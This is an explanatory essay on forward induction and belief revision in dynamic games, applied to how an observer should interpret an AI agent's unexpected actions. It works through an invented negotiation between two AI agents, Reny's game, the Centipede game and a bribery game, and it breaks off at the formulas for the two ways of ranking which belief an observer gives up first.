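# Interpreting an AI agent's unexpected actions: forward induction, rationality and inferred goals

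## What counts as an off-path action

An off-path action is one that had zero or almost zero probability under the observer's current theory of the agent. Forward induction is a rule from game theory for interpreting such actions. An observer who follows it assumes the action was deliberate and infers what the agent must have wanted or believed when choosing it. Game theorists have studied the rule since the 1980s, mostly for idealised players. It is also relevant to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and deal with other parties under little supervision, because they sometimes do things that the people watching them had ruled out.

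Take an invented example. A buyer and a supplier have each handed a negotiation to an AI agent, and the two agents must settle on one data format for exchanging orders. Each company has an in-house format and would like the other to adopt it, but a mismatch is useless to both. Before the question of format comes up, the buyer's agent can take a safe fallback, which is to go on exchanging orders by spreadsheet. If it declines, the two agents submit a format at the same moment, neither seeing the other's choice. The outcomes have these values for the two companies:

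| Outcome | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 2 | 2 |
| Both submit the buyer's format | 3 | 1 |
| Both submit the supplier's format | 1 | 3 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 0 |

In every earlier deal, the supplier's format won. The supplier's agent is certain that the buyer's agent expects the same again and will prefer the fallback, with a payoff of 2, to continuing, with a payoff of 1. Then the buyer's agent declines the fallback. Which format the supplier's agent should now submit depends on how it interprets that refusal.

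### Games, strategies and paths

The negotiation is a dynamic game, in which some moves come after others and the players can see at least part of what has happened before they choose. A description of such a game lists the players, the moves available to each at every point, what each knows at that point, and each player's payoff at every possible ending. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants that ending. It doesn't have to be an amount of money or reflect selfish motives.

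The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a strategy as a plan for all of a player's decision points, including those that the plan itself prevents the player from reaching. The buyer's agent therefore has four strategies, since even a plan that begins with the fallback must name a format. Perea (2010), in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*, leaves out choices at points the plan rules out, which reduces the number to three. The players' strategies together determine a single sequence of moves, called the path of play. The supplier's agent expected a path with only one move, in which the buyer's agent takes the fallback and nobody submits anything.

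Textbooks mostly speak of moves "off the equilibrium path", where an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. This report uses "off-path" more loosely, for any action that an observer's theory of the agent did not lead them to expect, so the same action can be off-path for one observer and routine for another. For example, the buyer's own engineers may have expected the refusal.

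Moves that a good theory excludes still matter, though Stalnaker (2016), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, notes that game theorists themselves sometimes find this puzzling. In the example, the choice at the first move depends on beliefs about what would follow a surprise. The buyer's agent cannot judge whether declining is worthwhile without some view of how the supplier's agent would react, even if the supplier's agent thinks a refusal is impossible. Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, makes the general point that whether a choice is rational depends on the players' policies for revising their beliefs as well as on the beliefs they start with.

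### Rationality and the theory of the agent

To reach its forecast, the supplier's agent had to assume that the buyer's agent had the payoffs in the table, expected the supplier's format to win, and would act rationally on both. An agent is rational if, at every point it reaches, it chooses what best serves its own goals given its own beliefs.

*Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2001) defines rationality exactly for a player with a given payoff type, which is one possible version of the player's goals, and given beliefs at each point in the game. A strategy is rational if, at every point it allows the game to reach, no other strategy that also reaches that point has a higher expected payoff given the player's beliefs there. This definition allows for bad goals and false beliefs, so a thief who waits outside an empty house because he believes someone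 is home is still rational.

The theory of the agent is everything else the observer assumed about what the agent wants, believes and expects. It is useful to keep this theory separate from the assumption of rationality, because the refusal contradicts only the two together. Either the supplier's agent was wrong about what the buyer's agent wanted or believed, or the buyer's agent did not act rationally, or both, and the refusal alone doesn't show which.

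Parts of the theory may never have been stated. The game theorists Brandenburger and Friedenberg, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describe a "context" of history and conventions that leads players to rule out certain beliefs. In the negotiation, the context was the record of earlier deals, and because of it the supplier's agent never considered that the buyer's agent might expect its own format to win.

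### Why Bayes' rule gives no answer

The ordinary way to learn from an observation is Bayes' rule. The probability of an explanation E after observing C is the probability of both together divided by the probability of C:

P(E | C) = P(E and C) / P(C)

Suppose the supplier's agent had given a refusal a probability of 5%, with 4% from the chance that the buyer's agent expected its own format to win and 1% from the chance of a software fault. After the refusal, the first explanation would have a probability of 0.04/0.05, or 80%, and the fault would have 20%. But the supplier's agent was certain that there would be no refusal, so the same calculation gives 0/0, and any division of probability between the explanations is consistent with what it believed before.

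Replacing the zero with a tiny number doesn't help much. If the expectation has four chances in a million and the fault has one, the rule again yields 80%. Swapping the two numbers yields 20%. The answer depends entirely on the ratio between two numbers that nobody had much reason to estimate carefully. This is why the definition of an off-path action includes "almost none".

Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021), in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games*, distinguish *updating* beliefs, after an event the player gave some probability, from *revising* them, after an event the player gave none. Revision needs its own rule, and reasonable-looking rules can lead to different beliefs. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, give an example with three firms. Each firm that invests earns the number of investing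 firms minus 1.5, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Firms A and B choose at the same time, then C chooses after seeing only B's choice. Everyone expects all three firms to invest, but B stays out.

By investing, C would earn 0.5 if A invested and lose 0.5 if A also stayed out. So C should invest only if it thinks the probability that A invested is at least one half. Under one widely used rule, players treat departures from the expected path as independent mistakes, so C still believes that A invested. Merotto and Wolitzky's rule also allows C to suspect that a shock affected both A and B, in which case C may stay out. Bayes' rule cannot be used to choose between these beliefs, because B's move had probability zero.

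The standard way to write a revision rule down is a conditional probability system. Here the observer does not start from a single set of probabilities and derive the rest by division. She has a separate set of probabilities for each thing she might observe. Each set must give probability one to the observation it belongs to, and the sets must fit together by the chain rule: if E is a special case of D, and D of C, then

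P(E | C) = P(E | D) × P(D | C)

Let C be the start of the negotiation, D the refusal, and E a refusal made because the buyer's agent expects its own format to win. Then P(E | C) = P(E | D) × P(D | C). If the refusal had a probability of 5% at the start, dividing both sides by that probability gives Bayes' rule. If it had probability zero, the equation becomes 0 = P(E | D) × 0, which is true for any value of P(E | D). The system must still contain a value for P(E | D), but the initial beliefs don't determine it. *Conditional belief types* (Di Tillio, Halpern and Samet, 2014) traces the idea of treating conditional probability as basic to Keynes, Popper and de Finetti, and credits Alfréd Rényi with the first rigorous version, in 1955.

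There is a more intuitive way to picture the same thing. Merotto and Wolitzky describe an ordered list of theories about how the game will go. The players use the theory at the top until something happens to which it gave probability zero, and then they move down to the next. The supplier's agent might have such a list:

1. The buyer's agent expects the supplier's format to win, and takes the fallback.
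2. The buyer's agent expects its own format to win, and declines.
3. The buyer's agent means to take the fallback, but a fault sends a refusal.

After the refusal, the observer would drop its first theory and adopt its second. Another observer could reverse the second and third theories and so attribute the refusal to a fault. Both orderings satisfy the chain rule, so a conditional probability system is a notation for revision rules and does not determine which one to use. Forward induction is a recommendation about how to order the theories.

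An observer does not need to list the possible unexpected actions in advance. Battigalli and colleagues imagine a player, Isa, who is certain that her partner Joe will quit the game. She can choose her first move without considering what she would think if he carried on, and form a view only if he does. They compared three standards of consistency for changing beliefs, the weakest of which suits a player like Isa, and found that all three lead to the same predictions under the usual formal version of forward induction. They add that the choice of standard may make a difference if a model restricts from the outset which beliefs players can hold, which matters when an interpretation relies heavily on context.

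### Four diagnoses of a surprise

An observer whose forecast has failed can explain the failure in four ways.

The agent may have slipped, meaning that its action was not its considered choice. For example, someone making coffee might reach for the milk but pour in orange juice. Game theorists call such a slip a tremble, after Reinhard Selten's 1975 work. Weibull (2015), in *Lecture 4*, summarises Selten's view that players have trembling hands, know that they do, and occasionally, perhaps very rarely, make mistakes. In the negotiation, the buyer's agent would slip if it settled on the fallback but a software fault sent a refusal.

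The agent may also have reasoned badly. Suppose a shopper wants the cheapest rice and reads both price labels correctly, but gets the division wrong and takes the bag that costs more per kilo. He took the bag he intended to take, but his plan was wrong. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, split rationality into optimal planning and consistency, which means that behaviour matches the plan. A slip breaks consistency, while poor reasoning breaks optimal planning. An observer who blames a slip can expect the agent to go back to its sensible plan, whereas a bad plan may well produce more bad moves.

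The agent may also hold a belief that the observer did not expect. For example, a neighbour carries an umbrella under a clear sky because she has heard a storm warning. Perea describes a game in which player 1 can stop at once and collect 3, or continue to a stage where both players choose simultaneously. Continuing makes sense only if player 1 believes player 2 is fairly likely to make a move called *g*, which no rational player 2 would make. When player 1 continues anyway, the only plausible explanation is that player 1 holds this belief. The belief underestimates player 2's rationality, but player 1 is still rational in holding it and acting on it. In the negotiation, the corresponding explanation is that the buyer's agent expects its own format to win.

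Finally, the agent may have a different goal from the one the observer assumed. A friend might take the slow train, although the fast one costs the same, because she likes the view along the coast. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use payoff types to represent an observer's uncertainty about a player's goals. Perhaps the buyer's company has decided to get rid of spreadsheets, so the fallback is worth 0 to its agent and even the supplier's format, worth 1, is an improvement.

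Slips and poor reasoning are failures of rationality. An unexpected belief or goal is consistent with rationality, but it shows that the theory of the agent was wrong. The distinction is not always sharp, since the shopper who botches his division also ends up with a false belief about which bag is cheaper. His error counts as poor reasoning because he had the right prices and went wrong in working out what they implied.

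### Learned policies and unfamiliar situations

So far the two negotiating agents have been textbook players with beliefs, plans and payoffs. Real agents of this sort are mostly built on language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce a probability for each possible next piece of text. To build an agent, developers put the model inside a program that supplies instructions and a record of events so far, treats the model's output as an action (such as sending a message or running a command), adds the result to the record and repeats. Developers first adjust the network's parameters until it predicts large amounts of text well. They then typically have it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the parameters again to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. The result is a learned policy, a mapping from situations to action probabilities that nobody derived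 from a written goal. Because the policy produces probabilities, two runs from the same situation can end in different actions. Whether such a policy has goals in a sense that would let an observer infer them is a separate question.

Whether an action is off-path depends on what the observer expected, not on whether the agent met similar situations in training. The two are easy to confuse when the agent's policy is learned. For example, the buyer's agent may have practised thousands of negotiations in which turning down a fallback brought a better result. Its refusal would then be ordinary behaviour for its policy, but still off-path because the supplier's agent did not expect it. An action can also be on-path in an unfamiliar situation, as when the buyer's agent receives a garbled order form unlike anything in its training and asks a human for help, as its engineers predicted.

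What an observer can learn from a surprising action depends on whether the situation was familiar to the agent from training. If it was, the action probably reflects a tendency that training reinforced and the observer did not know about. If it was not, the action may reflect only how the policy happened to carry over to a new case. This second possibility does not exist for a textbook strategy, because the player has chosen a move even for points she never expects to reach. A learned policy also produces some action at every point, but where a situation never arose in training, training shaped that action only indirectly.

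The same event can be novel in both ways for one party and familiar to another. After the refusal, the supplier's agent has to choose a format in a situation that its own theory had ruled out and that quite possibly seldom came up in its training. The buyer's agent may have been in that situation many times.

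## The forward-induction rule and the argument for it

After the refusal, the supplier's agent has to choose between explanations that its earlier beliefs did not rank. Under forward induction, it assumes that declining the fallback made sense for the buyer's agent and works out what the buyer's agent must have expected. In this game, that settles which format to submit. Game theorists took nearly two decades to state the rule exactly, and the versions they tried differ in how much an observer has to assume.

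### From equilibria to belief revision

Battigalli and Siniscalchi credit the earliest example of forward induction to the game theorist Elon Kohlberg. In 1986 Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published a theory of which equilibria are stable. Dynamic games often have several equilibria, and some depend on a threat that nobody would have good reason to carry out. One way to discard such equilibria is to treat any departure from the equilibrium as deliberate and ask whether the equilibrium still holds under that interpretation.

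This approach assumes that all players expect the same equilibrium. In *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, Battigalli (1997) doubted that players who meet once, without talking first, would share such an expectation. Some theorists explained a departure from the equilibrium by supposing that the player had a different one in mind. Battigalli asked why that player's theory should be considered wrong rather than the observer's.

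Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, had already tried to predict play from the players' rationality and information alone, without assuming equilibrium. His solution for dynamic games, extensive-form rationalizability, predicts that players will use strategies that survive repeated rounds of elimination. The first round removes every strategy that no belief could make sensible. Each later round removes the strategies that are sensible only if the player expects others to use already eliminated strategies, even when the remaining ones could explain what she has seen.

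Critics thought the procedure was contradictory, because it seemed to assume rational players at points that no rational player would reach. Battigalli replied with an equivalent description in terms of beliefs. Each player has a hierarchy of increasingly strong hypotheses about the others and always holds the strongest one consistent with her information. If play reaches a point that this hypothesis rules out, she moves to a weaker one, so she never has to believe something she has seen refuted.

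Battigalli (1996), in *Strategic Rationality Orderings and the Best Rationalization Principle*, explains why a hierarchy is necessary. An observer might assume that other players never use irrational strategies, counting a strategy as irrational unless it is the best reply to beliefs that are themselves rational. Under this strict standard, there can be moves that no fully rational player would make (his example is burning money in public). If someone makes such a move anyway, every plan she could be following counts as irrational, and the observer has no grounds for expecting one over another.

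He solved this by allowing degrees of rationality. A plan that would be best under some belief, however odd, is more rational than a plan that no belief supports. The best-rationalization principle is that a player should always attribute to her opponents the most rational strategies consistent with what she has seen.

### Strong belief

In a 2002 paper, Battigalli and Siniscalchi restated these ideas as explicit assumptions about how players change their minds. Their central notion is strong belief. A player strongly believes a hypothesis if she is certain of it at the start and stays certain as long as the history of play does not contradict it. They compare strong belief to a working hypothesis.

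The formal definition uses states. A state is a complete description of one way things could be: what each player would do at every point in the game, what each would believe there, and each one's payoff type. A hypothesis E is the set of states in which it is true, and [h] is the set of states in which the history h occurs. Let B_i,h(E) be the set of states in which player i, after seeing h, would give E a probability of 1. Then

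SB_i(E) = ⋂ B_i,h(E), over all histories h such that E ∩ [h] ≠ ∅

The condition on the right selects the histories compatible with E, which are those that occur in at least one state where E is true. The symbol ⋂ means that player i must be certain of E after each of them. In the notation of conditional probability systems, P(E | h) = 1 for every history h compatible with E. The definition does not restrict her beliefs after a history that contradicts E.

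For example, a shop manager who strongly believes that her accountant is honest will look for an innocent explanation of a missing receipt. She will do the same for the tenth missing receipt, and will give up the belief only when no innocent explanation is left. Strong belief is therefore hard to overturn, because any possible explanation consistent with it, however far-fetched, is enough to maintain it. Stalnaker independently developed much the same notion, which he called robust belief.

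### The outside-option game

The negotiation between the two agents is a version of the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option, a textbook game. In the original story, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Here the outside option, called Out, is the spreadsheet fallback, which gives payoffs of (2,2), with the buyer's listed first. Declining it is called In. The payoffs are then (3,1) if both agents choose the buyer's format, (1,3) if both choose the supplier's, and (0,0) if their choices don't match.

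Declining the fallback and then submitting the supplier's format gives the buyer's agent a payoff of at most 1, while the fallback guarantees 2. A rational buyer's agent therefore never follows this plan, whatever it believes about the supplier's agent.

The other plan is to decline and submit the buyer's own format. If the buyer's agent thinks there is a probability p that the supplier's agent will go along, this plan has an expected payoff of 3p. It is at least as good as the fallback, which pays 2, when p is at least two thirds. A rational buyer's agent that declines must therefore plan to submit its own format and believe that the supplier's agent is at least two-thirds likely to go along.

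Now suppose the supplier's agent strongly believes that the buyer's agent is rational. Declining the fallback is compatible with rationality, so the supplier's agent has to keep this belief after seeing the buyer's agent decline, and it becomes certain that the buyer's agent will submit its own format. The supplier's agent gets 1 from submitting the same format and 0 from insisting on its own, so it submits the buyer's format. If the buyer's agent is certain from the outset that the supplier's agent will reason this way, it expects 3 from declining, and declines. The supplier's agent's initial forecast that the buyer's agent would take the fallback is therefore wrong.

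The supplier's agent doesn't need to be certain of its interpretation at the last step. If it assigns probability q to the buyer's agent choosing the buyer's format, its expected payoff is q from giving way and 3(1 − q) from insisting, so giving way is better whenever q is above three quarters.

The inference also holds if the fallback is worth any amount v between 1 and 3 to the buyer's agent, not just 2. Declining still rules out the plan to submit the supplier's format, and it shows that the agent thinks its own format will win with probability at least v/3. That minimum is about 37% when v is 1.1 and 97% when v is 2.9. If v is below 1, an agent that declines might reasonably be planning to submit either format. If v is above 3, no rational agent would decline, so a refusal would contradict the assumption of rationality.

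However, the buyer's agent would choose Out if the supplier's agent held a different belief after a refusal. Suppose the supplier's agent would conclude that the buyer's agent is not rational after all and is about to submit the supplier's format. It would then insist on the supplier's format, expecting this to give it 3. The buyer's agent foresees this and can get at most 1 by declining the fallback, so it takes the fallback. Neither agent could do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is also an equilibrium.

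Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that both agents in this equilibrium are rational. At the start, each is also certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Assuming all this at the start of the game is therefore not enough to exclude Out. One must also assume something about which beliefs the agents keep after an unexpected move.

The refusal is consistent with either of two beliefs alone, that the buyer's agent is rational or that it expects the supplier's format to win, but not with both together. If the supplier's agent treats the pair as a single working hypothesis, the refusal refutes it, and the supplier's agent may give up the belief in rationality. If rationality alone is the working hypothesis, the supplier's agent has to give up the belief about what the buyer's agent expected. Strong belief in "A and B" therefore doesn't imply strong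 belief in A. Forward induction reaches its conclusion by giving the belief in rationality priority when beliefs have to be revised, and rival rules would give priority to something else.

### Levels of strategic sophistication

The supplier's agent could interpret the refusal by assuming only that the buyer's agent was rational. To predict the refusal in advance, it would have had to assume more, namely that the buyer's agent expected a particular interpretation. Battigalli and Siniscalchi organise such assumptions into levels of strategic sophistication:

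- A player at level 0 is rational.
- A player at level 1 is rational and strongly believes that the others are rational.
- A player at level 2 is at level 1 and also strongly believes that the others are at level 1.

Higher levels follow the same pattern. R stands for "everyone is rational" and SB(E) for "everyone strongly believes E of the others". Applying the operation CSB(E) = E ∩ SB(E) to R n times gives level n.

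In the negotiation, rationality rules out declining the fallback and then submitting the supplier's format. Level 1 rules out the supplier's agent insisting on its own format after a refusal. Taking the fallback becomes a mistake only at level 2. A buyer's agent at level 1 knows that the supplier's agent is rational but may not count on it to interpret the refusal as intended, so it could reasonably settle for the fallback's 2.

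The levels also determine how an observer's beliefs change after a surprise. She gives up no more of them than the evidence forces her to. An observer at level 2 begins by expecting the other player to be at level 1. If a move contradicts that, she falls back to expecting simple rationality until something contradicts that as well.

*Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria* (Reny, 1992) addresses how hard it is to justify rational play at points that players can reach only by violating rationality. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a four-move game of Reny's to show the fall from one level to the next, then change its payoffs to make a version of the Centipede game. In both games, the players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The table gives the payoffs if the game stops at each move, with player 1's first.

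| Game ends at | Who can stop | Reny's game | Centipede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | Player 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Move 2 | Player 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Move 3 | Player 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Move 4 | Player 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Nobody stops | | 4, 0 | 5, 3 |

The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the last move. In Reny's game, player 2 would stop at move 4, since a payoff of 3 is better than 0. Player 1 would therefore stop at move 3 and take 2. Player 2 would anticipate that and stop at move 2, taking 2 instead of 1. So player 1 should stop immediately and take 3.

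If she continues, player 2 has to explain why she turned down 3. No belief could justify a plan to stop at move 3, since that would give her 2 at most. She can get more than 3 only by reaching the payoff of 4 at the end, which requires player 2 to continue at move 4 and give up 3 for nothing. To keep believing that she is rational, player 2 therefore has to suppose that she expects him to be irrational, with a probability p of at least two thirds. Even if he stopped at move 2 in all other cases, which would give her 1, her expected payoff would be 4p + (1 − p), and this reaches 3 only when p is two thirds.

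A player 2 at level 2 begins by believing that player 1 is rational and that she strongly believes he is rational. After her move, he still believes she is rational but drops the second belief. He therefore expects her to continue at move 3, so he continues at move 2, intending to stop at move 4 and collect 3. If he had reasoned by backward induction, he would have expected her to stop at move 3 and would have stopped at move 2 himself.

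In Reny's game, player 2 cannot treat the two beliefs as separate working hypotheses, because player 1's first move is compatible with either belief but not with both, and player 2 would have to be certain of both at once. Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid the contradiction by nesting the hypotheses. The stronger one is the conjunction, "she is rational and strongly believes that I am", and the weaker one is just "she is rational".

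In the Centipede, an unexpected decision to continue has a different explanation. Player 1 gives up only 1, and she would get 3 if player 2 continued at move 2 and she stopped at move 3. She might be hoping for that while fully expecting him to be rational. Player 2 can therefore still believe that she is rational and that she takes him to be rational, and drop only a more sophisticated assumption about what she expects. He predicts that she will stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2.

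In both games, the observer expected player 1 to stop, but she continued. The games differ only in their payoffs, yet he should predict that she will continue again in Reny's game and stop in the Centipede. An observer who uses forward induction therefore needs to know quite precisely what the agent turned down and what it could still gain.

Forward and backward induction still make the same forecast at the start of both games, which is that player 1 stops immediately. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that their assumptions about strong belief lead to the same path of play as backward induction in any game where one player moves at a time, everyone sees all earlier moves, and no player is indifferent between different endings. The disagreement is about what an observer should believe after seeing someone leave that path.

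One objection is that a player might profit from seeming irrational. She could make a strange move in the hope that an observer will misread it and respond in a way that suits her. Battigalli concedes that extensive-form rationalizability does not allow for this. The players' hierarchy of hypotheses is fixed in advance and everyone believes at the start that the others use it, so nobody expects the trick to work. He says that most theories of dynamic games ignore the problem or, at best, "sterilize" it. Battigalli and Siniscalchi are similarly cautious about the best-rationalization principle. They present their result as showing what one must assume to use the principle, and call its assumptions about belief revision "rather strong".

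### Which explanations the observer can conceive of

An observer who strongly believes a hypothesis keeps believing it as long as some state in the observer's model is compatible with both the hypothesis and the evidence. The observer's conclusions therefore depend on which states the model contains. Game theorists call the collection of belief systems in a model its type space. So far, the supplier's agent could conceive of a buyer's agent with any beliefs.

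Battigalli and Siniscalchi rework the outside-option game with a smaller type space. In the negotiation example, the only type of buyer's agent in this space expects the supplier's agent to insist on the supplier's format. If it is rational, it always takes the fallback. Refusing the fallback therefore contradicts rationality, so strong belief in rationality does not restrict what the supplier's agent believes after a refusal. The supplier's agent may conclude that the buyer's agent is about to submit the supplier's format, and insist on that format itself. The result is Out, even though both agents satisfy every assumption that previously led to the opposite result.

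Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning*, give a social interpretation of such restrictions. Suppose everybody drives on the right, everybody knows that everybody expects this, and nobody likes accidents. If Ann sees Bob driving on the left, she cannot explain this by supposing he expected her to drive on the left too, because no one in that society could expect that. She has to conclude he is being irrational.

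They apply the same idea to the outside-option game through a "lady's choice" convention. In their version, Bob decides whether to enter, and Ann observes his decision. By convention, everyone expects a lady who gets to move to go for her own best outcome, so a rational Bob stays out. If he enters anyway, Ann cannot rationalise his decision, and she may well go for her best outcome, as the convention says.

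Adding the beliefs that the convention excluded makes Out impossible, even though allowing players to hold more beliefs normally makes more behaviour possible. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, attribute this to strong belief, which requires Ann to keep believing that Bob is rational unless his actions contradict it. Once the model contains a Bob who has a good reason to enter, entering no longer contradicts rationality, so Ann must still believe that he is rational. Without such a Bob in the model, she can believe anything about him if he enters.

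The restrictions can also leave the rule with no prediction. If every version of Ann in the model starts out certain that Bob will enter and then play for the outcome worth less to him than staying out, no version of her initially believes he is rational, so there is no such belief for the rule to preserve.

An analyst who knows the payoffs but not the context can still list the predictions that forward induction allows. Battigalli and Friedenberg prove that they are the sets of strategies that pass a particular test. For every strategy in a player's set, there must be a system of beliefs under which that strategy is optimal, which strongly believes that the other player's strategy comes from the other player's set, and under which no strategy outside the player's own set would be optimal. Three predictions pass the test in the outside-option game. Translated to the negotiation, they are:

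- The buyer's agent declines, and both agents submit the buyer's format.
- The buyer's agent takes the fallback, and the supplier's agent would have insisted on its own format.
- The buyer's agent takes the fallback, and the supplier's agent might have submitted either format.

Which of these applies depends on how the record of earlier deals affected the supplier's agent. The agent may never have considered that a buyer's agent could expect its own format to win. If so, it can form the idea when it sees the refusal, and the usual argument holds. But the record may instead work like the rule of the road and exclude such an expectation, in which case forward induction gives no reason to submit the buyer's format.

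Battigalli and Siniscalchi prefer models that contain every possible belief, because a smaller model can contain restrictions that nobody notices. Battigalli and Friedenberg treat the restrictions as part of the situation that the model should describe. I think both views mean in practice that an observer of a real agent has to state which explanations she has excluded, since the exclusions can reverse the conclusion.

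### The argument in premises

Suppose, then, that the observer can conceive of a belief or goal that would make the unexpected action sensible. The argument for interpreting the action by forward induction needs these premises about the agent:

1. The agent chose the action.
2. The agent has goals, and they persist through the episode.
3. The agent serves those goals competently in this situation.
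4. The agent knew what it was giving up.
5. If the action was a signal, the agent expected someone to interpret it.

If the premises hold, the action was the agent's best way to pursue some goal, given what it believed, and its next moves will serve the same goal. The observer should therefore keep assuming that the agent is rational and revise her view of what it wants or believes.

Game theorists often build the first premise into their models without stating it. Battigalli and De Vito distinguish what a player plans from what the player does. They show that the 2002 framework can be understood as assuming that players carry out their plans and that everyone remains certain of this whatever happens. Without that assumption, a refusal could be a one-off departure from a plan to take the fallback. The supplier's agent would then expect the buyer's agent to return to its old expectations and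 submit the supplier's format. Given the payoffs in the negotiation, if the supplier's agent assigns this explanation a probability above one quarter, insisting on the supplier's format is its better reply.

An agent's action helps predict its later choices when its goals persist. In a formal game, payoffs are assigned to final outcomes, so the same ranking of outcomes governs both the refusal and the choice of format. Suppose instead that the buyer's company tells its agent to reject spreadsheets, and a minute later tells it to close the deal on any terms. The agent might obey both instructions perfectly, but its refusal would be a poor guide to which format it submits.

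The third premise requires more competence in some games than in others. In the negotiation, the buyer's agent only has to notice that 1 is less than 2. In Reny's game, player 1 must compare plans that run over several moves, and player 2's interpretation assumes that she compared them correctly. The premise also concerns competence in the specific situation. An agent that negotiates prices well may still handle an unusual fallback clause badly, so its general record is only indirect evidence.

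An agent's choice to give up an alternative is informative only if the agent knew the alternative was available. If the fallback offer never reached the buyer's agent, its failure to accept is not evidence of which format it expects to win. The observer also needs some idea of how much the alternative was worth to the agent. Otherwise, a refusal may mean only that the agent disliked the fallback.

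The fifth premise, about signals, is needed only in some cases. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare recommend forward induction where off-path actions are deliberate attempts to influence other players, and backward induction where they are mistakes. But an action can be deliberate without being meant to influence anyone. The buyer's agent might decline because it has read, perhaps wrongly, that suppliers usually give way. The supplier's agent could still infer from the refusal that the buyer's agent will choose the buyer's format, even if the buyer's agent didn't expect that inference. The premise is needed when the buyer's agent has no such independent reason for confidence and declines only because it expects the refusal itself to change what the supplier's agent does.

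## Which belief to give up first

Under forward induction, the supplier's agent should keep its belief that the buyer's agent is rational and revise its belief about what the buyer's agent expected. With a long enough record of earlier deals, the supplier's agent might reasonably keep its belief about those expectations and give up its belief that the buyer's agent is rational. An observer therefore needs an order of epistemic priority, a ranking of her beliefs by how readily she would give them up.

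### Why the observer has to choose

Let R be the hypothesis that an agent is rational, and T the observer's theory of what it wants and expects. Suppose the agent's action is compatible with R and with T, but not with both together. As in the negotiation, an observer who strongly believes the conjunction, SB(R ∩ T), is then free to believe anything, while one who strongly believes R, SB(R), must give up T. If she instead strongly believes T, SB(T), she must give up R.

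She can combine SB(R ∩ T) with either SB(R) or SB(T), but she cannot hold both SB(R) and SB(T), because after the action she would have to be certain of both R and T, which cannot then both be true.

SB(R ∩ T) does not imply SB(R), so game theorists say that strong belief is not monotonic. At any single moment, anyone who is certain of "R and T" is also certain of R. But R alone is compatible with more histories than "R and T", so strong belief in R requires certainty at more points in the game.

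An observer who puts rationality (R) first will still give it up when no goal or belief could make sense of the agent's action, for example if the agent turns down a fallback worth more than anything it could still get. But if she puts her theory (T) first, she never has to give it up, because an irrational agent with the expected goals and beliefs might do anything.

### The bribery game

Catonini (2017), in *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings*, uses a small game to show that the order in which beliefs are given up can reverse a prediction. Ann can try to bribe Bob, a public officer. If she does, Bob can accept or report her. If he accepts, Ann can carry out her plan, or she can repent and go to a prosecutor, which harms them both.

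| What happens | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe | 0 | 0 |
| Bribe, Bob reports | −2 | 0 |
| Bribe, Bob accepts, Ann repents | −1 | −3 |
| Bribe, Bob accepts, Ann carries out her plan | 1 | 1 |

Bob believes Ann is certain he would report a bribe. If she is also rational, she will not offer one, since she would expect to get −2 instead of the 0 she gets by not offering, but she then offers one.

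Bob can draw inferences about Ann by working out which of her strategies could be rational. Bribing him and then repenting gives her a payoff of −1 at best, so no belief could justify it. Bribing him and then carrying out her plan gives her 1 if he accepts and −2 if he reports. If she thinks he will accept with probability p, her expected payoff is p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, which is at least 0 when p is at least two thirds. So if Ann is rational and offers a bribe, she thinks Bob will probably accept and intends to carry out her plan.

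Bob's best reply depends on the probability q that she will go through with it. His expected payoff is q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3 if he accepts and 0 if he reports, so he should accept if q is above three quarters.

If Bob gives priority to rationality, he concludes that Ann didn't believe he would report her. He is then certain that she will carry out her plan, so he accepts. If Ann foresees this, she offers the bribe and both get 1. The theory that she is certain he would report her cannot be right.

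If Bob gives priority to his theory, he keeps believing that Ann was certain he would report her. She would then have expected the bribe to leave her 2 worse off, so he concludes that she is irrational. An irrational Ann might also repent after he accepts, although this would leave her with −1 instead of 1. If Bob thinks the chance of this is above one quarter, he reports her. Ann can therefore remain certain that he would report a bribe, and she doesn't offer one.

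The payoffs are the same in both cases, and so is Bob's initial theory. Only the strength with which he holds it differs.

Each line of reasoning corresponds to a procedure for eliminating strategies. Catonini's Selective Rationalizability gives priority to rationality. It eliminates as many strategies as it can by reasoning about rationality alone, and only then applies the theory. In the bribery game, the first round removes Ann's plan to bribe and repent. The second removes Bob's plan to report, because he must now expect her to carry out her plan. The third removes Ann's option of not bribing. The theory then requires Ann to believe that Bob would report, but none of his remaining strategies fits that belief. The procedure ends with an empty set, which means the theory is incompatible with the players' reasoning. Catonini leaves open whether the players would then discard the whole theory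 or keep part of it.

Strong-Δ-Rationalizability, an earlier procedure by Battigalli and Siniscalchi, gives priority to the theory. Δ is the set of beliefs that the theory allows, and the procedure applies this restriction from the first round. Ann must believe that Bob would report a bribe, so her only remaining option is not to offer one. From then on, Bob cannot explain a bribe as the choice of a rational Ann who fits his theory, so he may accept or report it. Since he might still report it, Ann's belief is still allowed, and the procedure predicts no bribe.

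In the notation of the previous section, where CSB(E) = E ∩ SB(E), the assumptions behind the two procedures are:

- Priority to rationality: CSB^∞(T ∩ CSB^∞(R))
- Priority to the theory: CSB^∞(R ∩ B\*(T))

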